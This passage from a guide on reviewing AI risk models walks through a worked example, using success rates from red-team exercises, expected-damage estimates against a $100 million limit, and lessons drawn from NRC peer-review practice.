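The number of attempts has the widest effect, and its true range may be even wider because the question was unclear. But the success rate matters most for the decision, since it is the only input that could bring the total below $100 million by itself. Its range is the 95 percent confidence interval for 12 successes in 200 exercises. If the true rate were 3.7 percent, just low enough to meet the limit, the developer would still see 12 or more successes about 7 percent of the time. If 800 exercises gave the same 6 percent, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.5 to 8 percent, and the success rate alone could no longer bring the total below the limit.

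All four inputs could also be too high at once. Suppose each range is a 95 percent interval of a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that are uncertain by a factor rather than a fixed amount. The chance that the total is below $100 million is then about 10 percent if the errors are independent and about 25 percent if they all move together, so the claim fails in both cases.

### Comparing it with a reference estimate

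The regulator's own reference model gives $120 million.

| Input | Developer, corrected | Reference | Reference divided by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Attempts per group | 6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Success rate | 6% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Damage per success | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | 0.80 |
| Damage per year | $162 million | $120 million | 0.74 |

Both totals are over the limit. The models differ most on attempts, which is another reason to repeat that question. The reviewer should not let the developer choose the lower value for each input, because this would give $72 million, a total that neither model supports.

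The comparison would not have revealed the error in the attack steps. Before the correction, the success rate was 3 percent in the developer's model and 4 percent in the reference, so the reviewer would probably have investigated the number of attempts first. To find the error, someone still had to read how the developer reached 3 percent.

### Applying an update

While preparing its response, the developer finishes a new version of the AI model with the same tools. It repeats the exercises, and this time 16 of the 200 attacks (8 percent) succeed. Expected damage rises to $216 million.

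That is a third more than $162 million, and a rise of 25 percent triggers a partial review, so the update needs one. It does not need a full review, because the method is unchanged and the new version's test scores are within the range the experts considered. Three outside reviewers check the new exercises and ask whether the estimates of groups and attempts still hold for a stronger model.

The difference between 12 and 16 successes might easily be due to chance, but if reviewers accepted that objection from the developer, they would reward developers for running tests too small to detect a change.

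### A decision the reviewer could defend

The reviewer can defensibly conclude that the risk model does not show that expected damage will stay below $100 million, and that the regulator should not approve the release based on that claim. The best available estimates are $162 million for the original version and $216 million for the new one. The risk model is not good enough even to rank two safeguards until the developer repeats the question about attempts and lets testers attack the safeguards freely.

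The developer could still make its case by taking credit for safeguards. Murray and colleagues leave them out because determined attackers can currently get around most of them, but suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If a share *s* of the groups can get the AI model's help and the rest attack as they did before, the expected damage from the original version is

$30 million + *s* × $132 million.

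This is below the limit if *s* is less than 53 percent. For the new version, *s* would have to be less than 38 percent. Stopping all 300 test requests does not show that *s* is that low, because groups can keep trying. The developer would need Grade 3 evidence on its safeguards and would have to allow for groups that switch to a competitor's model.

After the review, it is still unknown how many attacks a typical group makes and how closely the simulated networks resemble those of real companies. The calculation leaves out any improvement in companies' defences, which could make the estimate too high. The average damage of $1.5 million may be too low if a few attacks are extremely expensive. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. The decision should list these gaps so that nobody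 mistakes $162 million for a forecast.

### Signs of a poor review

A careless reviewer could have read the same exercise records and written only that the developer should "explain the attack steps more clearly". The developer would have added a paragraph and the reviewer would have closed the finding, leaving the total at $81 million.

Findings that concern only documents are therefore a warning sign. An NRC working group complained that operators overused the label "documentation only" (NRC, 2014). When a document is missing, reviewers may have been unable to check the analysis at all. In one of Fong and Pfefferkorn's examples, peer reviewers could not find the documentation for an uncertainty range. The operator promised to add it to the report, but NRC staff also wanted a justification for the range and an assessment of its effect on the results.

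A review in which no number changes is also suspicious, though there can be a good explanation. In another example, reviewers found no evidence that an operator had checked its less important accident sequences. The operator replied that its analysts had checked them several times while drafting the model, and that the standard did not require a record. NRC staff accepted this, and the model stayed the same. A review that changes nothing should at least show which figures the reviewers recalculated and which assumptions they varied.

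A good review report also states what the reviewers examined and what the result cannot be used for. The NRC's positions on the PRA standard, which Sandia National Laboratories publishes, require a peer-review report to list the requirements covered and explain how far the reviewers examined each element.

Regulators can fail this test too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes how an NRC panel criticized an approval that let a plant leave a broken emergency generator out of service for 21 days. The panel could not tell from the written evaluation how the staff had assessed the chance that the remaining generator would fail from the same cause. The owner had also assumed in its risk model that all other safety equipment would be available during the repair.
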